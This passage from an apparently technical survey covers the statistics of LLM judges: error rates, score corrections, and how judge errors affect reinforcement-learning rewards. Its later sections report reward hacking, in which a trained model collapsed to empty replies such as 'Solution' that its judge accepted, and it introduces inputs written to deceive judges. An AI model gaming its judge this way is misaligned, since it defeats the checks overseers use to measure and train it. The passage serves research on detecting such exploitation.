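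*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) classifies measures by how they weigh different errors and, separately, by how they treat the class mix. Balanced accuracy adjusts for the mix but not for how much worse one error is than the other, which labelled data cannot determine. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* describes deciding which error matters more in medicine as a clinical decision, not a statistical one. In question answering, the decision belongs to whoever will use the scores, and a rough ratio is often enough. Anyone who is sure that a missed violation is at least five times as bad as a false alarm can choose Judge A without knowing the exact ratio.

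### What to report

A report on a judge should give the false-accept rate, the false-reject rate, and the numbers of wrong and correct answers tested. Readers can use those four figures to calculate every measure in this section and to recalculate it for data with a different share of correct answers. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was 93.7% on Liu and colleagues' balanced set, but the same error rates would give 90.9% on a set where 90% of the answers are correct.

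A suitable summary figure can follow the counts. Balanced accuracy is reasonable for comparing judges across labelled sets with different mixes of correct and incorrect answers, and expected cost is reasonable for choosing a judge when the costs are roughly known. The report should state which class is positive if it gives precision or F1, and the assumed costs and θ if it gives expected cost. When several models supplied the answers, it should also give the counts for each model, since an average can hide an error like Llama 3.1 8B's.

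## How judge errors distort a reported score, and how to correct it

The score in most question-answering tests is the share of answers that the judge accepts. That share includes some wrong answers and leaves out some correct ones. Its expected value, p, is

p = θ × (1 − FRR) + (1 − θ) × FAR

The first part comes from correct answers that the judge accepts, the second from wrong answers that it accepts. Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line,

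p = FAR + J × θ

where J is Youden's J. For a perfect judge, FAR is 0 and J is 1, so p equals θ. An imperfect judge has a flatter line, and false accepts lift its lower end above zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the example of a judge with a false-accept rate of 30% and a false-reject rate of 10%, so J is 0.6. The formula gives these scores:

| True accuracy | Expected raw score | Error in points |
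|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 40% | 54% | +14 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 70% | 72% | +2 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

The raw score is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. Judge errors also shrink the differences between models. Models with true accuracies of 60% and 70% get raw scores of 66% and 72%, so a 10-point gap appears as 6 points.

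The crossover point is FAR / (FAR + FRR), which equals P<sub>+</sub> in Thakur and colleagues' model of leniency. At that accuracy, false accepts and false rejects cancel out. This probably explains why GPT-4 Turbo's average score on TriviaQA was so close to the human one. Its P<sub>+</sub> was 0.69, and people marked 69.8% of the answers correct. With the same error rates, the judge would give a model with a true accuracy of 30% a score of about 35%. A raw score that matches the human score is therefore weak evidence that the judge makes few errors.

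### Inverting the formula

Solving the equation for θ gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

θ̂ = (p − FAR) / (1 − FAR − FRR)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the judge accepts 660 of 1,000 answers. People mark another 200 randomly chosen answers from the same model and find 120 correct and 80 wrong. The judge rejects 12 of the 120 and accepts 24 of the 80, so its error rates are the 10% and 30% used above. The corrected score is (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 60%.

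### The uncertainty of a corrected score

The correction uses three estimates, and each one adds uncertainty. With n judged answers, m<sub>W</sub> labelled wrong answers and m<sub>C</sub> labelled correct ones, the variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)² × FAR(1 − FAR)/m<sub>W</sub> + θ̂² × FRR(1 − FRR)/m<sub>C</sub> ] / J²

The first term is the sampling error in the raw score. The second comes from estimating the false-accept rate and has a large weight when many of the model's answers are wrong. The third comes from estimating the false-reject rate and has a large weight when many are correct. Dividing by J² reverses the flattening of the line. If the judge shrinks real differences to 60% of their size, restoring them also enlarges the noise.

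In the example, the three terms are 0.00022, 0.00042 and 0.00027. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.0 points and a 95% interval from 50.1% to 69.9%. The usual interval for the raw score is narrower, from 63.1% to 68.9%, but it excludes the true value of 60%.

Judging more answers would help very little, because it reduces only the first term. With an unlimited number of judged answers and the same 200 labels, the margin would fall from 9.9 points to 8.6.

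*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends an interval that also adjusts for small samples. The adjustment adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, adds about two of each to the counts behind the raw score, and shifts the centre slightly. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 49.7% to 69.9%, close to the unadjusted one. The adjustment matters more when the judge makes no errors on the labelled answers, because the unadjusted formula would treat an error rate of zero as known exactly.

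In 10,000 simulated tests, each with these error rates, 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy tried. The raw score's interval almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies.

### Corrected scores below 0% or above 100%

If the judge accepts a smaller share of the answers than its estimated false-accept rate, the corrected score is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) got negative scores when it used a judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's error rate on titles not in the catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected scores were negative.

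A judge that accepts everything gives a raw score of 100%, and the correction formula can then only return 100% or more. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of work by transaction-handling agents, while human reviewers confirmed 23. No correction can recover those defects from the judge's verdicts, because the verdicts are all the same.

The formula also requires the right input, which is the share of answers that the judge accepted. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) entered each judge's accuracy instead, and reports corrected values above 100% in 30 of 35 cases. A judge with both error rates at 10% has an accuracy of 90%, and entering 90% returns 100% regardless of how many answers were correct. These results are better evidence that the formula was misapplied than that it is flawed.

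### Dividing the labels between correct and wrong answers

The variance formula can help researchers decide which answers to label. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives a rule for the split that gives roughly the shortest interval when both error rates are small:

m<sub>W</sub> / m<sub>C</sub> ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(FAR / FRR)

The researcher first runs a pilot on, for example, ten correct and ten wrong answers to estimate the ratio of the judge's error rates. The researcher then uses the rule to split the remaining labels between correct and wrong answers.

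For the example judge and a model that is right 90% of the time, the raw score is 84%, and the rule assigns about 150 of 200 labels to correct answers and 50 to wrong ones. If the number of judged answers is very large, this split gives a margin of 7.5 points, compared with 8.9 for an even split. The split that minimises the variance exactly, 171 correct answers and 29 wrong ones, gives a margin of 7.3 points, so the rule's margin is only 0.2 points wider even with an error rate as high as 30%. For a model that is right 60% of the time, an even split is nearly ideal.

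The rule is easy to follow with answers written for the study but harder with answers collected from models, because researchers can't choose the mix of right and wrong answers. Using the judge's verdicts to find likely wrong answers would distort the error rates unless researchers reweighted the results.

### Marking the answers by hand instead

The same 200 labels could estimate the model's accuracy directly. In the example, 120 of the 200 answers are correct, which gives 60% with a margin of 6.8 points. The corrected score has a margin of 9.9 points, so using the 1,000 verdicts made the estimate less precise.

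If the two error rates are equal and the supply of judged answers is unlimited, the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than hand marking only when J is above about 0.71. The true accuracy must also fall within a range around 50%, which is 17% to 83% when J is 0.80. When accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, a small random sample of hand-marked answers is already precise, so the judge can improve the estimate less.

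*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* placed seven judges on this scale using Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Judges of short factual answers are usually well above the limit. The corrected score would have about a third of the variance of a hand-marked score, given GPT-4 Turbo's error rates on TriviaQA and unlimited verdicts from the judge.

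### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen estimator is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). It calculates the judge's score minus the human score on the labelled answers and subtracts that difference from the raw score, without estimating the two error rates separately. If the judge accepts 66% of the labelled answers and people accept 60%, PPI lowers the raw score by 6 points.

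PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

θ̂ = (share of labelled answers that are correct) + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled answers − judge's score on the labelled ones)

With λ = 1, PPI++ is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses hand marking alone. The researcher sets λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. In large samples, PPI++ therefore can't have a higher variance than hand marking alone.

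Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even ordinary PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The table applies the variance formulas to two judges, each with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labelled answers chosen at random. The second judge has GPT-4 Turbo's approximate error rates on TriviaQA.

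| Method | Margin: FAR 30%, FRR 10%, true accuracy 60% | Margin: FAR 9%, FRR 4%, true accuracy 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Hand marking alone | 6.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.9 points | 4.9 points |
| PPI | 6.5 points | 4.3 points |
| PPI++ | 5.6 points | 3.9 points |

The choice of correction method matters most when the judge is inaccurate. In simulations by Chen and colleagues where both of the judge's error rates were 40%, Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

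They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used the human votes on 10% of the comparisons, fewer than 50 per pair, and repeated the random split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about the win rate. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46 on this task, so the result is weak evidence about judges that compare an answer with a reference.

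*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* adds some support from other data, reporting that significance tests with a PPI correction kept their intended false-positive rate on four sets of real judge scores.

### Why the two methods disagree

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* nevertheless recommends Rogan–Gladen, because it still works when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled data and the test data. The two papers' recommendations are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about where the labels come from.

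Rogan–Gladen uses the labelled set only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of labelled answers that were correct (120 of 200), which also estimates the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that a maximum-likelihood method that adds this information to the same model of judge errors is as efficient as PPI++ in large samples. Adding it helps if the labelled answers are a random sample of the test answers, but otherwise biases the estimate.

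Suppose the judge's error rates stay the same, but θ<sub>L</sub> of the labelled answers are correct and θ of the test answers are. The expected error of ordinary PPI is then

(1 − J) × (θ<sub>L</sub> − θ)

If J is 0.6, and 75% of the labelled answers but only 50% of the test answers are correct, PPI returns 60%. The raw score would also be 60%, so PPI doesn't correct it at all. The error of PPI++ is the 25-point difference between the two accuracies multiplied by 1 − λJ, which is larger than PPI's error because the variance-minimising λ is below 1. Rogan–Gladen returns 50%, the correct value.

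*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated this situation with a test accuracy of 50% and labelled sets in which 25% to 75% of the answers were correct. Of the five methods tried, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range. Chen and colleagues assume random labelling throughout and leave this kind of shift to future work.

Researchers should therefore choose the method based on how they collect the labels. PPI++ suits a random sample of the answers under test. Rogan–Gladen suits a set with a fixed mix of correct and wrong answers, such as Liu and colleagues' 600 of each, or an older set from a weaker model, provided that the judge has the same error rates on the answers under test.

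That condition is hard to meet. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, is much more lenient towards underspecified answers than towards answers that name the wrong thing. If a stronger model names the wrong thing less often but is still vague, the judge's false-accept rate changes along with the model's accuracy. Error rates measured on ordinary answers may also not hold for answers written to deceive the judge. When the cause of the variation is known, such as answer length, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests correcting the scores for short and long answers separately and then averaging them. Each group then needs enough labels of its own.

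### When the judge treats two models differently

Comparing two models with one judge seems safer than measuring either alone, because the judge's errors might cancel. If the error rates are the same for both models, the judge only shrinks the gap. If they differ, the expected gap between the raw scores of models A and B is

J<sub>B</sub> × (θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>) + (1 − θ<sub>A</sub>) × (FAR<sub>A</sub> − FAR<sub>B</sub>) − θ<sub>A</sub> × (FRR<sub>A</sub> − FRR<sub>B</sub>)

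Only the first term depends on which model is better. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses an equivalent formula to show that the ranking is wrong only if the sum of the other two terms has the opposite sign from the first term and is larger in magnitude. The risk is especially high for successive versions of the same system, because the true gap between them is often small.

A judge's error rates differ between the models it grades often enough to be a concern. Selvam and Ghosh, for example, found such differences in judges from 2026. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how these differences affect a corrected comparison.

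The study used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions with written reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each question and the reasoning, but not the final answer letter or a reference answer. They decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. The true label was whether the model had chosen the right letter, so nobody had to label the answers by hand.

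Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest as the test. The error rates and J come from the calibration questions:

| Subject and judge | FAR: Gemma 3 | FAR: Qwen | FRR: Gemma 3 | FRR: Qwen | J: Gemma 3 | J: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 65.2% | 60.5% | 25.4% | 1.2% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 56.5% | 44.7% | 25.4% | 2.5% | 0.18 | 0.53 |
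| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 49.1% | 43.1% | 11.3% | 5.3% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 23.6% | 24.8% | 12.2% | 8.1% | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The false-accept rates are far higher than those of judges with a reference answer. In biology, the two models differ most clearly in false rejects. As the judge, Gemma 4 31B rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 2.5% of Qwen's. The difference between its false-accept rates for the two models could be due to chance.

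Both judges have the same false-reject rate for Gemma 3 in biology, which suggests that the cause lies in Gemma 3's responses. The model may sometimes have chosen the right letter with poor or almost no reasoning. A judge that followed its instructions would reject such a response, but the response would be labeled correct, so the rejection would count as an error.

On the biology test questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a true lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the formula above predicts a raw gap of −12.2 points, made up of +2.5 from the true lead, +2.8 from the extra false accepts and −17.5 from the extra false rejects. The observed gap was −11.5 points, which put Qwen ahead even though it was less accurate.

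Fiedler then tried several corrections. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
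| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
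| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

The shared correction represents a common shortcut, in which a researcher who already has labels for one model, here Qwen, reuses the judge's error rates for a new one. In biology, this nearly doubled the gap by which Gemma 4 31B had put the weaker model ahead, from −11.5 to about −21.8. When both models share one set of error rates, the false-accept rate cancels out of the comparison, and the correction divides the raw gap by J, here 0.53. Because J is positive, a shared correction can enlarge a gap but never reverse its sign.

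Using separate error rates removes this bias, but the biology intervals are too wide to show which model is better. Gemma 3's J was close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates.

PPI++ was the only method that ranked the models correctly in biology, but its estimates of the better model's lead were about three times too large. Three of its four biology intervals missed the true value. PPI++ is unbiased over many random splits, so an unlucky choice of calibration questions is a plausible explanation for these errors. Results from the two judges aren't independent checks on this, because both sets of PPI++ estimates depend on the same calibration questions and labels.

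In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but correcting their scores with shared error rates gave Qwen a clear lead with both judges. A researcher who checked only the difference in J would have missed this problem, because its intervals included zero for both judges. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

The gap between two models' raw scores can also be correct by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the two models at 72.3% and 69.8%, although their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The raw gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6 because the judge overrated both models by almost the same amount.

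Fiedler's simulations isolate the effect of the difference in J. The true gap between the models was 5 points, and the first model's J was 0.3. When the second model's J was 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and J for each model, with intervals, and the difference in J for every comparison. This requires labels for each model, so it saves less labeling than sharing error rates across models. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ does not solve the problem. If it uses labels from another model and the models' accuracies differ, it avoids bias only when λ = 1/J, which reduces it to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

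Correcting each condition separately requires a fair number of labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two experimental conditions, with 48 labelled rows in each. The correction reduced the difference between them from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the main rater's labels gave a difference of 7.0. The interval for the corrected difference included zero, and the paper concludes that there were too few labels to support a headline result.

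### Moving the pass mark

Sometimes the only question is whether a model is good enough, for example whether fewer than 10% of its answers are wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, leave the judge's score as it is and move the pass mark. If the limit on wrong answers is α, a model exactly at the limit would have this share of its answers rejected:

α′ = FRR + J × α

If a judge accepts 9% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of correct ones, a limit of 10% wrong answers becomes a limit of 12.7% rejections. For a very lenient judge, the adjusted limit is below 10%. With Llama 2 70B's error rates as a judge on TriviaQA, a model with 14.7% wrong answers would have only 10% of its answers rejected, and would just meet the unadjusted limit.

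The method then lowers the limit further to allow for uncertainty. For a 5% risk of passing a model that should fail, the reduction is

1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × FAR(1 − FAR)/m<sub>W</sub> + (1 − α)² × FRR(1 − FRR)/m<sub>C</sub> ]

These are the three sources of error from the Rogan–Gladen variance, calculated for a model exactly at the limit. The two methods use the same equation, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats them as one estimator.

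The next table applies the formulas to the first judge, with 10,000 verdicts and 200 labelled answers, of which 20 are wrong. The last column shows how good a model must be to have an even chance of passing.

| Test | The model passes if | True share of wrong answers for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hand marking alone | People mark fewer than 6.5% wrong | 6.5% |
| Judge, error rates estimated from the 200 labels | The judge rejects fewer than 10.2% | 7.2% |
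| Judge, error rates known exactly | The judge rejects fewer than 12.2% | 9.4% |

Using the judge helps a little, but knowing its error rates exactly would help much more. Feng, Shen and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". They found it in simulations and in tests on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of model responses. Methods based on PPI usually passed more of the good models than theirs did, especially with poor judges, but didn't match a test given the exact error rates. The advantage of the *Noisy but Valid* method is that it shows which of the judge's errors is limiting the test, and so whether a different judge would help.

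The paper describes its control of false passes as guaranteed, but the proof allows an extra error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. With 20 labelled wrong answers, that error may not be negligible. The 5% figure also assumes that the researcher chose the judge using other data. If the researcher tried several judges on the same 200 labels and kept the one with the best error rates, those rates would look better than they are, and more bad models would pass.

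## What each error does when the verdict trains a model

Researchers can correct a reported score after the judge has finished. They have less chance to correct the judge's errors when the verdicts train a model, because each error influences the answers the model gives next.

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question and gets a numerical *reward*. Training then adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reward is 1 if an LLM judge accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so answers with above-average rewards become more likely. If every answer in the group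 gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Random errors weaken the signal

If the judge makes random errors at fixed rates, the expected reward is 1 − FRR for a correct answer and FAR for a wrong one. The difference is Youden's J, which would be 1 for a perfect judge. As long as J is above zero, training still favours correct answers on average, but the signal is weaker relative to the noise.

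This can be true even when most rewards go to wrong answers. If a model is right 10% of the time and the judge has a FAR of 10% and an FRR of 20%, the judge rewards 80 correct answers and 90 wrong ones out of 1,000. But a correct answer is still eight times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

The argument fails if the judge's errors depend on something the model can learn to produce. The table gives the expected rewards from two hypothetical judges. Both have a FAR and an FRR of 10%, but the second always accepts wrong answers that open with a certain phrase. At the start of training, one wrong answer in ten opens with that phrase.

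| Answer | Judge with random errors | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 0.10 | 0 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On a labelled set with this mix of answers, the two judges would have the same confusion matrix and a J of 0.80. In training, the second judge gives the phrase a higher reward than a correct answer. As the model uses the phrase more often, the judge's false-accept rate rises from 10% towards 100%, and the average reward also rises.

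### Correcting the rewards

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for random errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The *backward correction* replaces each reward with

(reward − FAR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single verdict, and it needs both error rates. The *forward correction* needs only the false-reject rate. It gives an accepted answer a weight of FRR and a rejected one a weight of FRR − 1. With a FAR of 10% and an FRR of 20%, the values are:

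| | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Rejected answer | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |
| Average for correct answers | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average for wrong answers | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backward correction restores the full difference of 1, but dividing by a small J makes the rewards very noisy. The forward correction leaves the difference at 0.7. It works by making wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely.

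To test the corrections, the researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and flipped the verdicts at random. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The model, apparently Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 20.3% before training.

| FAR | FRR | J | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 27.0% | 31.5% | 31.1% | 31.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.70 | 20.4% | 31.1% | 31.6% | 31.8% |
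| 15% | 30% | 0.55 | 17.2% | 29.4% | 30.7% | 31.8% |
| 20% | 40% | 0.40 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

Both corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the forward correction held up better as J fell. The simple theory suggests that a weaker signal should only slow learning, but in the last two rows, training without correction left the model worse than before.

GRPO may be part of the reason. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, error-free rewards are all 0 and the model doesn't change. With a FAR of 10%, the judge accepts at least one of the eight 57% of the time, and unless it accepts all of them, training makes the accepted answers more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but they add noise. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 shrank the gap between error-free and uncorrected training from 9.3 points to 6.5.

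It is less clear why the corrections work. Both only rescale the rewards or add a constant to them, which does not change the average direction of training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the corrections, so the researchers left that step out of the corrected runs. The uncorrected runs apparently kept it, so some of the difference in results may come from that step instead of the corrections.

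A simpler training method without that step gave similar results, scoring 54.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark uncorrected, 67.9% with the backward correction and 69.2% with the forward one. Less noise can't be the whole explanation either, because in the GRPO runs the backward correction tripled the variance of the training updates, while the forward correction reduced it by about 10%.

Cai and colleagues also trained four models without adding errors. The rewards came from a rule-based checker, an LLM judge, or the checker with "appeals". In an appeal, TinyV, a small LLM judge, re-examines a random sample of the answers the checker rejected. The share it overturns estimates the checker's false-reject rate, which the forward correction then uses.

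| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| LLM judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Checker with appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

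For all four models, the forward correction gave the best average and the LLM judge did worse than the plain checker. In an audit of 500 answers, an LLM judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Whatever the share of correct answers, those counts imply a J of at most 0.04, barely above chance. The paper doesn't make clear whether this judge also supplied the training rewards.

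The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover errors tied to the style of an answer. They tested one such case, in which the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and both corrections still worked well. But the false-accept rate was 20% in every format, so the model couldn't get more wrong answers accepted by changing their format.

### Training with very high error rates

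In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much less damage from random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and checked each program with three unit tests, which compare its output with the expected output. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response had no properly marked code block.

In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes reversed every test result for all 16 programs written for a problem. When they did this 20% of the time, the reward late in training was within 1 percentage point of the error-free result of 0.890. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower than the error-free result. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from 2.9 points below the error-free result to 1.8 points above it, and reflects only variation between training runs evaluated on the same 90 validation problems.

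Reversing a whole group's results is a mild kind of error because it preserves the size of the differences between the programs and changes only their sign. When the researchers reversed 10% of individual programs' results, the best reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864, but it fell only to 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at the same rate. An LLM judge usually errs on individual answers, so the whole-group result probably understates the harm its errors would do.

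A second experiment varied the two error rates separately. The table gives each run's highest reward on the validation problems, measured without errors. The model's reward was 0.487 before training.

| | FAR 5% | FAR 15% | FAR 30% | FAR 40% | FAR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRR 5%** | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| **FRR 15%** | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| **FRR 30%** | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
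| **FRR 40%** | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| **FRR 50%** | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

One high error rate did little harm if the other was low. With a FAR of 5%, raising the FRR from 5% to 50% left the reward almost unchanged, at 0.896 compared with 0.892. With a FAR of 50% and an FRR of 5%, the reward was 0.878. Plesner and colleagues warn against concluding from this that false rejects are preferable, because their method can't distinguish the two errors.

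For each group of programs, one random draw decided whether to turn all passes into failures, and another decided whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these happened, every program got the same reward and the model learned nothing about correctness. If both happened, the differences between the programs were reversed. The probabilities are:

- Differences preserved: (1 − FRR) × (1 − FAR)
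- Differences reversed: FRR × FAR
- Differences erased: FRR + FAR − 2 × FRR × FAR

Swapping the two rates doesn't change how often the differences survive, disappear or reverse. With rates of 50% and 5%, in either order, they survive in 47.5% of groups, disappear in 50% and reverse in 2.5%. The gap between 0.896 and 0.878 is therefore probably due to chance. Another pair of swapped rates has a gap in the opposite direction, with 0.860 for an FRR of 50% and a FAR of 15%, and 0.886 for the reverse.

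The grid used the same single random seed for every setting, so it provides no measure of variation between runs. The run with an FRR of 40% and a FAR of 50% stopped early, and the 0.781 is an average of two records. Picking each run's highest reward also biases the results upward.

In the bottom right cell, both rates are 50%, so J is 0 and the test results carry no information on average. The reward still rose from 0.487 to 0.781, probably because the researchers left the penalty for a missing code block unchanged, which let the model learn to format its programs and finish them within the length limit. Formatting may also explain much of the improvement elsewhere in the grid.

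The experiment closest to question answering used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The share of correct answers rose from 54.0% before training to 60.0% with error-free rewards and 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. Each setting had only one run, but the result agrees with the main finding that moderate rates of random error need not prevent learning.

### When the model finds the error

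The results were less reassuring when Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with LLM judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the judge's own reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, so false rejects were not the main difference between them. The model may have learned to exploit the smaller judge, but the two reward curves came from different problems, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that it did.

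A training run by Zhao and colleagues gives much clearer evidence of exploitation. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far larger model, and it had the reference answers. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and replied only with openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." Its replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), and the judge consistently accepted them.

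Training can favor a reply like this even if the judge sometimes rejects it, as long as its average reward is higher than that of a real attempt. Suppose a model is right half the time, and the judge has a FAR of 10% and an FRR of 5% on real attempts. The average reward for a real attempt is then 0.525. In a separate test, the same judge accepted "Solution" as the answer to 69% of the questions in one dataset. At that rate, the empty reply would get a higher average reward, 0.69.

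Once the model gives only empty replies, further training may not correct it. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of eight empty replies if the judge accepts them all, because they all get the same reward, just as eight correct answers would.

The error rates in this run and the grid can't be compared directly, because the two used different tasks and models, and Zhao and colleagues give no false-accept rate for the judge on ordinary answers during the run. But the contrast supports the conclusion that an average false-accept rate doesn't show whether a model can find and repeat the false accepts. In the grid, a random draw decided which failures counted as passes, so no way of writing a wrong program could make a false accept more likely. In the collapsed run, the model could get false accepts by writing just a few words.

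A labelled set of ordinary answers could easily miss this weakness. Llama 3 70B, a judge of similar size, accepted 11.7% of the wrong answers in Thakur and colleagues' TriviaQA test, but almost all of those answers were real attempts. If no wrong answer in the set consists only of the word "Solution", the measured rate doesn't show how the judge would treat one, and neither does an expected cost calculated from that rate.

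Researchers who train with a judge therefore need to keep measuring its false-accept rate on the model's current answers, by having people or a more reliable checker mark a fresh random sample of the answers it accepts. The judge's average reward is a poor warning sign because it rises both when the model improves and when it learns to exploit the judge. The sudden drop in reply length was a better warning sign in this case, but a model that learned to write long, convincing wrong answers would not show this drop.

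## Comparing clean and attacked answers

The wrong answers in most labelled sets are honest mistakes or imitations of them. A system can also get a judge to accept text that contains no correct answer, as the model in the collapsed training run did. A judge's error rates on these two kinds of input can be very different, so researchers test the judge in both a clean condition and an attacked condition, where the inputs are written to deceive it. The *attacked false-accept rate*, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of these deceptive inputs that the judge accepts.

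### Attacks that ignore the true answer

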